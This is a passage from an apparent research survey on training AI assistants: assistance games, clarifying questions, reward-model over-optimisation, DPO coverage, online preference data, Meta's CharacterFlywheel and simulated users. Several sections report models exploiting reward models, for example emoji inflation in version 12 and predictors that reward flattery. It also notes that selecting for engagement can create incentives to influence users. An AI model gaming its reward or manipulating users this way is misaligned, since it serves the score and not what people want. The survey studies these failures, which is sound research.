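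Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a person going about their own business is a poor teacher. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. If the person knew the robot was learning, they would explain these things, and the robot could ask what the button with a steam symbol does.

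They turned this into a game with two players, a person H and a robot R. At the start, the person observes θ, a set of numbers that determines how good each outcome is. The robot knows only which values of θ are possible and how likely each one is. In each round, both see the state of the world *s*, both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Each sees what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises

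$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where *a* stands for an action and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on what it has seen. Nothing in the formula rewards teaching or asking. Both are worthwhile because the robot earns more for the pair once it knows θ. Researchers now call this and similar set-ups assistance games. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that the big difference between the players is what they know. The person has knowledge of the goal, and the system has to learn about it by interacting.

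An example from the 2016 paper shows how a person can benefit from teaching a robot what she values. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples gives her 1.02, but the robot then concludes that she wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 0.02 less from her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

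A person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. With the robot watching, making one of each is the best choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The same behaviour therefore means something different when a learner is present, and a record of people acting alone doesn't include the teaching they would have done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. A computer program produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment shows how a good teacher would behave but not whether people teach this way.

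The original game also assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that θ never changes, which doesn't fit the claim that wishes form during the conversation. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant helping someone who is still learning which of several options they like. In simulations, assistance improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner, but an assistant that ignored that the person was still learning could do worse than no assistant.

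In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's private information vary from round to round. They measure the gap between the pair's reward and a set fraction of the best joint policy's reward, and they give the first provably efficient algorithms for learning to play such repeated games. However, the results require algorithms for both players, and a developer can choose only the assistant's.

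### Planning to find out

The 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and others, compares assistance with the more familiar approach of reward learning. Shah explained the argument on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast. In reward learning, one module first infers what people want, and then another acts on the result. An assistant does both at once, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later.

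Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at work and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. A system that has to determine what she wants before it acts can't form that plan.

An assistant can also limit its questions to what it will need. A system built only to learn Alice's preferences might reasonably ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide from invading Martians. An assistant that considers what it is likely to do can wait to ask until the answer would affect its actions. It can learn from ordinary behaviour too, and help straight away. If Alice starts collecting pie ingredients, the assistant can fetch a mixing bowl. Alternating between separate learning and acting modules, for ten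 steps each, doesn't provide these benefits, because neither module accounts for what the other will do.

Shah distinguishes what an AI system does from how its developer trains it. The paper is about what the system does, and he says that training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves as an assistant. The paper also assumes perfect agents. A perfect assistant would assign a probability to every reward function Alice might have and update them all whenever she acted, which takes far too much computation in realistic cases. So the paper is a good argument for building models that ask people questions, but it doesn't establish whether live people have to take part in training.

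### What a question is worth

A small calculation shows how the choice of training partner affects whether a model learns to ask. Suppose someone wants a letter proposing to cut their hours. With probability 0.6 they want letter X, which proposes a four-day week, and with probability 0.4 they want letter Y, which proposes shorter days. The right letter scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. Asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the score, for the person's time and patience, and always gets a true answer.

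$$\text{Guess X: } 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{Ask first: } 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

Asking is better by 0.3. In general, asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is smaller than the probability that the best guess is wrong, which here is 0.4.

Now suppose the model trains with a partner who always says which letter it wants in the first message. The model scores 1 if it starts writing at once and 0.9 if it asks, because asking lowers its score by 0.1 and reveals nothing new. It learns not to ask. When it later meets real people who don't say which letter they want, it guesses and scores 0.6 with each of them, 0.3 less than if it had asked. This problem would not show up in its training scores, since it was getting every letter right.

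The partner doesn't have to state its wish every time. Suppose it does so in a share *v* of conversations, and the model has to adopt one habit for all of them. Never asking earns 0.6 + 0.4*v*, which is more than 0.9 once *v* exceeds 0.75. A more capable model would ask only when the wish was missing, but to learn the difference it would need enough practice with incomplete requests, which a simulated user that volunteers too much doesn't provide.

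Comparisons of single replies can discourage questions too. An annotator who chooses between a finished letter and a question sees the delay the question causes but not the better letter that would have followed. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that ordinary RLHF discourages models from hedging or asking for clarification because it trains them to produce highly rated single replies.

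None of this proves that the training partner has to be a live person, since a developer could program a simulated one to say less. But the developer would need to know how much real people leave out and how they answer questions, and that information has to come from people at some point.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Earlier work on assistance games had mostly used about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in Minecraft while looking at a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant watches, moves around, and places or breaks blocks. Each correct block that either of them places or breaks earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

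A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's early attempts to place blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to test possible moves before choosing one.

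Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant entirely with a model of a person. To build the model, they recorded five people constructing houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with help from an experienced player. Of the eight designs they tried for the model, the two that assumed people act almost perfectly predicted people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The designs that produced the best assistants combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

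Recording people with a helper present also helped a little. A model that imitated only the assisted sessions predicted what people do when they have help with an error score of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for one that imitated only the solo sessions. The difference comes from only five people, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

Sixteen real people then tested the assistant, each building the same house under four conditions in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's help than alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with full RLHF, which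 they thought hard to apply to a game where most single actions are just movements.

AssistanceZero is good evidence for training a model on whole interactions with a partner whose goal it has to discover. It is weaker evidence for live contact, because real people took part only before and after training. In some ways it supports restriction, since a model of human players built from 18 recorded sessions was enough to train an assistant that strangers found useful. But this result may not carry over to chatbots, because a blueprint is a much simpler goal than most people bring to a chatbot, and it stays the same while the player builds.

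Laidlaw and colleagues also leave live users out of their plan for applying the method to language models. One language model, possibly fine-tuned on real conversations, would play a person with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge has the task description, it would still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the simulated person. The plan is close to the simulated training that Suh and colleagues did.

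### Learning from users' follow-up messages

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue more directly for learning from real users. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, uses what users say after a disappointing reply and the tastes revealed in their earlier conversations.

Users in WildChat often retry a request with feedback but rarely offer praise. Only about 1% of their messages expressed satisfaction, since satisfied users often leave. A system that learned only from praise would therefore miss most of the useful information. Messages with feedback are also short, averaging 272 characters compared with 725 for opening requests.

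In one version of the method, user-guided rewrites, the model learns to prefer a reply revised in light of the user's message over its original reply. In the other, user-based rewards, it learns from the best and worst of its candidate replies, as scored against the user's profile. Both versions show the model the profile during training, so it can learn to treat people differently.

People's tastes differ a lot. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half liked long, informative replies and 36% liked short ones. A reward model with one score for everybody would tend to serve the larger group in each case.

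Jin and colleagues started from a Llama model with eight billion parameters and compared their two versions with several baselines. One baseline rewrote replies from scratch without seeing the user's feedback. Another used the same requests and a reward model but no user profiles. Two more learned only to imitate the better reply in each pair, and did worse than training on the contrast between the two replies. For the main test, the team held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged each new reply against the one ChatGPT had originally given. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new reply won when every model could use a profile of the user.

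| Training | Fits the user's tastes | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| Rewards without profiles | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| User-based rewards | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

User-guided rewrites raised the overall score by 23.6 points, and rewrites without the users' feedback raised it by 16, so the feedback accounts for about 7.6 points, or a third of the gain. Profiles helped mostly in matching users' tastes. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions with no particular user in mind, the version with profiles won 83.4% of comparisons and the version without them won 73.3%. After adjusting for reply length, the gap almost disappeared, at 77.9% and 77.0%.

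Ten recruited participants confirmed part of the result. Each judged replies at 50 points in the conversations, and they preferred the two new versions to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time. But they were judging a random sample of other people's conversations, and o3 only simulated the users' verdicts, so the study couldn't establish whether the original users would have got what they wanted.

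Training on data from 1,268 users produced a better model than training on a similar amount from ten, which suggests that the number of users matters as well as the amount of data. Without a reward model to filter out poor prompts and unhelpful feedback, the gain on the user-based test fell from about 23 points to 2.5.

All of this training used stored conversations between users and ChatGPT, so no user talked to the model while it was learning. Jin and colleagues believe that an online loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own users, would bring "major gains" over fixed data, but they didn't test it. Their maths experiment used simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step in a solution, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The study is therefore evidence for using real people's requests and replies, but it can't show what live updating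 would add.

### Reactions and wishes

The main objection to learning from people's behaviour is that it doesn't reliably show what they want. A user who accepts a deferential letter may want to be deferential, or she may want to be firm and have chosen badly. In the extreme case, someone who pursues one goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. The host Daniel Filan raised this with Shah on AXRP (2020), and Shah agreed that it is a problem unless one makes further assumptions.

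A common assumption is that people choose roughly what is best for them, with some random mistakes. This rules out the extreme case but can still mislead. Shah told TalkRL that a system making this assumption might infer from aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. He thought this was in some sense accurate, judging by what those countries do rather than say, but perhaps not what anyone wanted the system to learn. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slight errors in a reward function can lead to directly harmful behaviour. It proposes that an assistant should instead increase people's ability to influence what happens, without trying to infer their goals.

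Defenders of assistance games reply that the assistant's reward in their theory depends on the true θ, and that a person's reaction is only evidence about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant gains nothing from a person's mistaken approval.

The leading question from the case for restriction shows how the reply works. Twenty per cent of people wanted a formal letter, and the leading question got a "yes" from all of them and from most of the others, 90% of people in total. If the question changed only what people said and not what they wanted, an assistant that understood this would conclude from a "yes" that the chance of the person really wanting a formal letter was

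$$\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.22$$

which is barely higher than before it asked. It would still do best to write a personal letter, and its expected value would be 0.48, exactly what it would get without asking anything. The neutral question raises that to 0.66. This assistant therefore has a reason to ask neutrally, whereas an assistant rewarded for doing what people say they want has a reason to lead them.

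For this to work, the assistant needs an accurate model of how people answer, since if it took every "yes" literally, its own question would mislead it. Training also needs a way to calculate the reward from the true θ. This was possible in Minecraft because the computer had the blueprint, but a developer has no blueprint for a live user, so a loop such as Cursor's has to reward the reactions it can observe. The theory's answer to the objection is therefore easiest to implement with simulated people, whose goals the developer has written down.

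Advocates of live contact can also point out that stored comparisons are reactions too, and need just as much interpretation as live ones, but the annotator is no longer there to explain them. A live user can explain what she meant when the model asks, and correct it when it misunderstands her. This helps most when the mistake is easy to see, as it was for the user whose essay came out too short, but someone who has said yes to a leading question may never realise there is anything to correct.

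## Whether preference data collected in advance still fits the model

A stored comparison records what someone thought of two particular replies. It can go out of date because people change. If four-day weeks become common, for example, a firmer letter to an employer may become acceptable. It can also lose its value because the model changes. If this year's model writes a kind of letter that annotators never saw from last year's model, their verdicts on the old letters may still be right, but a developer can learn little from them about the new ones. Most research on stale preference data concerns changes in the model, which can happen within a single training run.

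### How training outruns the data

Training makes high-scoring replies more common, which can lead the assistant to produce replies unlike any that a person has judged. The reward model's scores for those replies are unreliable.

Training favours the guesses that are too high, so the errors don't average out. Suppose a hundred new kinds of letter are equally good, and the reward model's errors vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point. The kind that scores highest will be overrated by about 2.5 points, and the assistant learns to write that kind.

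Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people, and its choices trained smaller "proxy" reward models. As the team optimised a language model against a proxy, the large model's score for the replies rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

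$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here *d* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) The score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and further training makes the replies worse. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

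Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a given amount of data can take a model. In their theory, the greatest possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is how much replies vary in quality, and *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), moving the model further adds risk without adding to the possible gain. The logarithm also makes extra data a slow remedy. Ignoring *p*, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge, the predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

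The theory assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others. In practice, a model that has learned to write better letters can offer better ones for the next comparison. The theory therefore omits a major reason to collect fresh data.

### A letter that nobody judged

DPO can go wrong even when it fits the stored comparisons perfectly. Suppose a model can write three letters to an employer: a personal one, a formal one and an ultimatum threatening to resign. Annotators compare only the first two and prefer the personal letter nine times in ten. The table shows the starting model and two assistants that DPO could produce.

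| | Personal | Formal | Ultimatum | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Assistant A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Assistant B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

DPO looks at how much the probability of each compared letter has changed, and takes the difference:

$$\text{A: } \log\frac{0.81}{0.45} - \log\frac{0.09}{0.45} = \log 9 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \log\frac{0.009}{0.45} - \log\frac{0.001}{0.45} = \log 9$$

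The two assistants have the same loss. With β at 1, the logistic function turns log 9 into 0.9, which matches the annotators exactly, so no assistant could fit the data better. But B almost always writes the ultimatum and has become much less likely to write the letter people preferred.

A developer could tell the assistants apart by having each write some letters and computing a KL penalty on them. The penalty would be much larger for B, because about 99 in 100 of its letters would be ultimatums, each 9.9 times as probable as under the starting model. Nobody would have to judge the letters. A large penalty shows only that the assistant has moved a long way towards something the comparisons don't cover, not that the ultimatum is a bad letter.

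Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a general result of this kind. They define coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a reply and the starting model's:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

*Global* coverage means that some finite *C* works for every possible policy. *Local* coverage requires this only for policies within a set KL divergence of the starting model. If the comparisons come from the starting model, DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while RLHF with a reward model needs only local coverage. When its coverage condition holds, each method falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the average squared error of its learned reward on replies like those in the data. The local *C* is never larger than the global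 one and can be much smaller.

In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the starting model never writes the third reply, so the KL divergence of the bad policy is infinite. RLHF avoids this because it computes its penalty on the assistant's own replies and because developers usually bound the reward scores. In the letters example, with β at 1, RLHF would produce assistant B only if the reward model scored the ultimatum about 6.2 points above the personal letter, which would mean predicting that people prefer the ultimatum 99.8% of the time. A reward model could make that mistake, but DPO can produce assistant B without any error on the data.

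As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which combines DPO on stored comparisons with a KL penalty on replies the model writes during training. On a summarisation task, their larger model won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. Its KL divergence was also lower, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. Full RLHF still had a higher win rate. HyPO's improvement over DPO came only from using the model's current replies, which no person or reward model judged.

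### The same replies in a different order

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training, and also tested why the online version did better. They used four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They relabelled the data with a preference model of 11 billion parameters and treated its judgments as correct. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, but the online version generally still did better at the same KL divergence.

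Online training may have done better because the model sees many more kinds of reply. To test this, the team saved every reply and verdict from an online run and trained an offline model on them. Keeping the original order would have repeated the online run. When the data was shuffled, the offline model did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm, so the replies didn't have to come from exactly the current model.

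The team tested four other explanations:

- **Better replies in the dataset.** Offline training on replies from the finished online model improved only slightly on the starting model.
- **Better judgement.** Offline models picked the winning reply in the original dataset 60% to 70% of the time and online models less than half the time, yet the online models wrote better replies.
- **A different loss function.** When training only imitated the winning replies, the gap generally remained, though not on Chat Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data did as well as online training, so coverage explained more.
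- **Larger models.** The gap narrowed slowly as models grew but did not close.

The shuffling result is compatible with the theorem, even though the shuffled data included everything the online model had written. The theorem gives the conditions a method needs for a guarantee, and part of RLHF's protection comes from checking the assistant's current replies. Shuffled data adds variety but not that check. If the assistant starts to favour ultimatums, an online method gets a verdict on them at the next step. In a shuffled dataset, that verdict may have come much earlier, when the assistant rarely wrote them. Tang and colleagues also found that offline training often lowered the probability of winning replies while lowering that of losing replies by more. This happens to the personal letter in assistant B.

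*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers a theory of why it matters when comparisons are collected. Each round of training brings the model closer to its target, so its next replies are more informative to compare. In a simplified setting with large enough batches, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor every round. If all comparisons come from the starting model, the error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. But the paper also describes a way of choosing informative comparisons before training that needs only two rounds, so careful selection can replace some of the fresh comparisons.

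### How current the replies need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote replies for training. The copy replied to real users' opening messages from WildChat, and a fixed reward model ranked the replies. On AlpacaEval, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Offline DPO, which never updates the copy, raised this to 53.2%. Updating the copy every ten training steps gave 81.6%, and updating it at every step gave 83.1%.

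On a maths test scored against known answers, updating every hundred steps gave 58.9% correct and updating at every step gave 58.7%, compared with 53.7% for offline training. The same hundred-step delay made training on chat requests unstable. Replies to chat requests also tended to get longer as the model exploited the reward model's preference for length, so using fresh replies did not remove the reward model's biases. The study is good evidence for training on recent replies, but no human judged the replies, and a slight delay did very little harm.

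The advantage of training on a model's own replies also depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared one round of DPO on stored replies with one round on the model's own replies, both labelled by the same preference model. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own replies and 3.1 from stored ones. Zephyr, which started lower, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from stored ones. Phi-2, the smallest, got slightly worse after training on its own replies.

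After a round of training on stored replies, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own replies and only 3.0 from more stored ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits from high-quality examples close to what it already writes. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), training on a model's own output can correct how it ranks the replies it produces but does little to teach good behaviour it rarely shows. If a model never asks the woman whether she wants to mention her illness, new verdicts on its letters won't easily teach it to ask.

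New human judgments provide information that new replies alone cannot. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared offline RLHF with a method that updates both the reward model and the assistant after every 64 choices. The method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The team, at Google DeepMind, projects by extrapolation that a million choices would match offline RLHF trained on a billion.

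This is strong evidence for labelling while the model trains, although some of the gain comes from choosing pairs well and from a small adjustment that keeps training stable. The "human" choices came from a reward model trained on real human feedback, which gave labels immediately and whose preferences stayed fixed. The result therefore supports a steady supply of new judgements, which paid annotators could provide, but it doesn't test whether the judge should be the person who needs the letter.

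### Making a fixed judge last

Developers often update only the replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, scores the assistant's own replies with a public reward model and collects no new annotations. The requests come from HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset. The developers also considered a dataset with broader and more complex requests, but the reward model did not score the replies consistently. This limitation influenced which requests they used for training.

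A fixed judge can stay accurate as the model changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct while a small language model trained against it. Across 25,600 answers per run, the judge's probabilities differed from the true success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge. The average reward the judge gave never rose above the model's real accuracy. But these questions had an answer key, unlike the question of whether someone would want to threaten her boss, so "correct" meant the same thing throughout.

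Other methods are designed to get more from old comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights them to estimate how training would go on the model's current replies. This can help when some stored replies resemble the current ones, but it can't help with ultimatums if no stored comparison includes one. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model alongside the assistant through self-supervised learning on the assistant's new replies. That may keep the reward model usable for longer, but without new human judgments it can't learn a preference that nobody has expressed.

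### Real conversations and paid judges at Meta

The fullest account from a working product is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Users can create these characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built all of the versions from Llama 3.1, tested seven before the public launch in July 2024, and released the other eight by April 2025.

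After each release, Meta filters users' conversations for privacy and safety, then selects a varied sample. Conversations with any one character can make up at most 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges. Annotators read a conversation and rank alternative next replies by how engaging they are. Separately, they chat with a character and judge its replies as they go. Meta trains reward models on these rankings and uses them to help train the next version. Live users therefore provide the requests and earlier conversation, but the main judgments come from paid annotators and affect users only when Meta releases a new version.

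Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on later batches of comparisons. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who had chatted with the characters themselves. Guessing would score 0.500.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| October 2024 | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
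| November 2024 | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
| December 2024 | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

The November reward model's accuracy on the December batch was 0.546, only slightly better than guessing. Retraining with December's data raised it to 0.669. Accuracy was higher on conversations that annotators only read, where retraining raised it from 0.619 to 0.742.

People's tastes probably hadn't reversed, because the December reward model did slightly better on September's comparisons than the September model had. The old judgments were still useful but didn't cover the new situations. The conversations and the replies both changed between batches, so it is hard to say which component of access caused the drop. The judges' role stayed the same, and Meta kept their instructions largely consistent. Some of the remaining error is disagreement between people. In a separate test, reward models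 reached about 71% to 73% accuracy on comparisons where three annotators agreed, but about 59% to 62% when a randomly picked annotator's choice was treated as the correct answer.

A second test better isolated the effect of the conversations. Starting from the same model, the team trained one version on conversations with the latest release and another on conversations with earlier releases. In a live trial, the version trained on the more recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the product at all during the test, and breadth reflects how regularly people used it. Nie and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison.

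The result shows the value of current requests, including the conversations that led up to them, but not of live judges, because the training method used reward models in both cases. Recent conversations also bring the model's own habits back into training. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. Meta now removes such patterns from the conversations before using them.

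Engagement can also differ from what people want. An assistant that writes the woman a good letter on the first try could get less engagement than one that needs six rounds of corrections, or one so pleasant that she stays to chat. For a companion character, more use may be a better sign of enjoyment, but someone can enjoy a conversation and still wish they had spent the evening differently. Meta did track some things closer to what users asked for, such as the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But it reported only engagement for the test of recent conversations, so the test can't establish that those conversations taught the model more about what people want.

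### Version 12 and users' reactions

Fresh data didn't prevent over-optimisation in version 12 of Meta's model. A reward model for user conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, for conversations with internal testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live trial, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta responded by aiming for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning. Later versions improved engagement again, but the threshold is based on only a handful of releases of one product.

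Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then approved the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so the predictor learned to give those high scores too.

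Another problem was that some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so a predictor could score well by identifying the topic instead of assessing the reply. It could also credit the latest reply with satisfaction that an earlier one had produced. Both problems come from treating a reaction as a judgment of one reply, and they would apply to old reactions as well as live ones.

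The paper isn't entirely consistent about how Meta used the predictors. Its description of the method includes them in a combined reward based mainly on annotators' preferences. According to the later discussion, Meta used them only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples. In both accounts, annotators' judgements had the most influence.

Users' behaviour still affected development through the live trials. Meta typically gave a new version to about 10% of users for a week, compared it with the current one, and treated the change in engagement as the main measure of success. After version 12 did badly, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data. Over several releases, Meta was selecting for models that people used more, even though no single reply earned a reward because a live user reacted to it. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of outer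 selection could bring out incentives to influence users.

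## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Nobody can tell from last year's log how the woman would answer a question that only this year's model generates. A developer can get an answer from a simulated user as often as they like, but how closely it resembles what she would have said depends a great deal on how the developer built the simulator.

### Building a simulated user

The usual method is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to play a person. Suh and colleagues built three simulators this way. Each receives a summary of the user's goal and instructions to stay in character, make little effort and occasionally get things wrong. The basic version writes every message itself. The next version starts with a real WildChat user's opening message and writes the rest. The most elaborate version also receives a randomly chosen style, such as being impatient, typing carelessly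 or asking for things the assistant can't do.

These simulators need little or no human data, which helps explain why they are popular. But their developers trained the underlying models to be helpful and clear, and telling a model to act like a user doesn't remove those habits. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this with quiz questions in *Flipping the Dialogue*. The simulated user asked a question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model and a weaker assistant, stayed in its role 80% of the time.

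Naous and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on what users write. They took 343,951 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal without the details. They then trained a small Llama model to predict the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, or to produce an end marker where the user had left. Researchers can't steer the simulator towards a task without a summary, but if the summary is complete, the simulator mostly repeats it.

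The resulting simulator, UserLM-8b, stayed in its role 94% of the time on the quiz test. A detector of AI-written text rated UserLM-8b's opening messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. Suh and colleagues used much the same method with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 269,000 conversations.

### How an assistant learns from a simulator

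In Suh and colleagues' training, a small Qwen assistant holds five separate conversations from the same starting point. The judges' average score is the reward for each. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each reward *r* with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

If the rewards are 8, 7, 7, 6 and 5, the mean is 6.6, so training makes the assistant's replies in the first three conversations more likely and its replies in the other two less likely. All five conversations use the same user style, because otherwise the assistant could lose reward just because a user was impatient. A full run takes about 100,000 simulated conversations.

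The simulator determines which situations the assistant practises, although it doesn't give the score in this set-up. If a simulated user volunteers every requirement, the assistant learns not to ask questions, as in the earlier letters calculation. The assistant also gets no practice with muddled answers if the simulated user always answers clearly.

### A test with 283 people

Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator, keeping the starting assistant, judges and training method the same. They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it.

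The assistant trained against the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval ran from 46.5% to 54.9%, so the training may have had no effect. A second assistant, trained against the fine-tuned simulator, won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the first. Participants often found the second assistant's writing more personal and aware of context, though some thought it too long. The improvement is real but modest, since people still preferred the untrained assistant about two times in five.

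This comparison changed both the simulator and the source of the opening requests. The basic role-playing simulator invents its requests, whereas the fine-tuned simulator starts from real ones. A separate test on WildBench helps distinguish the two effects. WildBench has 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the assistant's next reply. Suh and colleagues used different judge models for this test, so that an assistant couldn't win just by having learned to get high scores from the judges used in its training.

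| What the assistant trained on | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against untrained assistant, people | Score with an unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 51.1% | – | 61.1 |
| Basic role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-playing with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% | Not tested | 74.7 |
| Role-playing with real openings and varied styles | 61.3% | 57.7% | Not tested | 76.8 |
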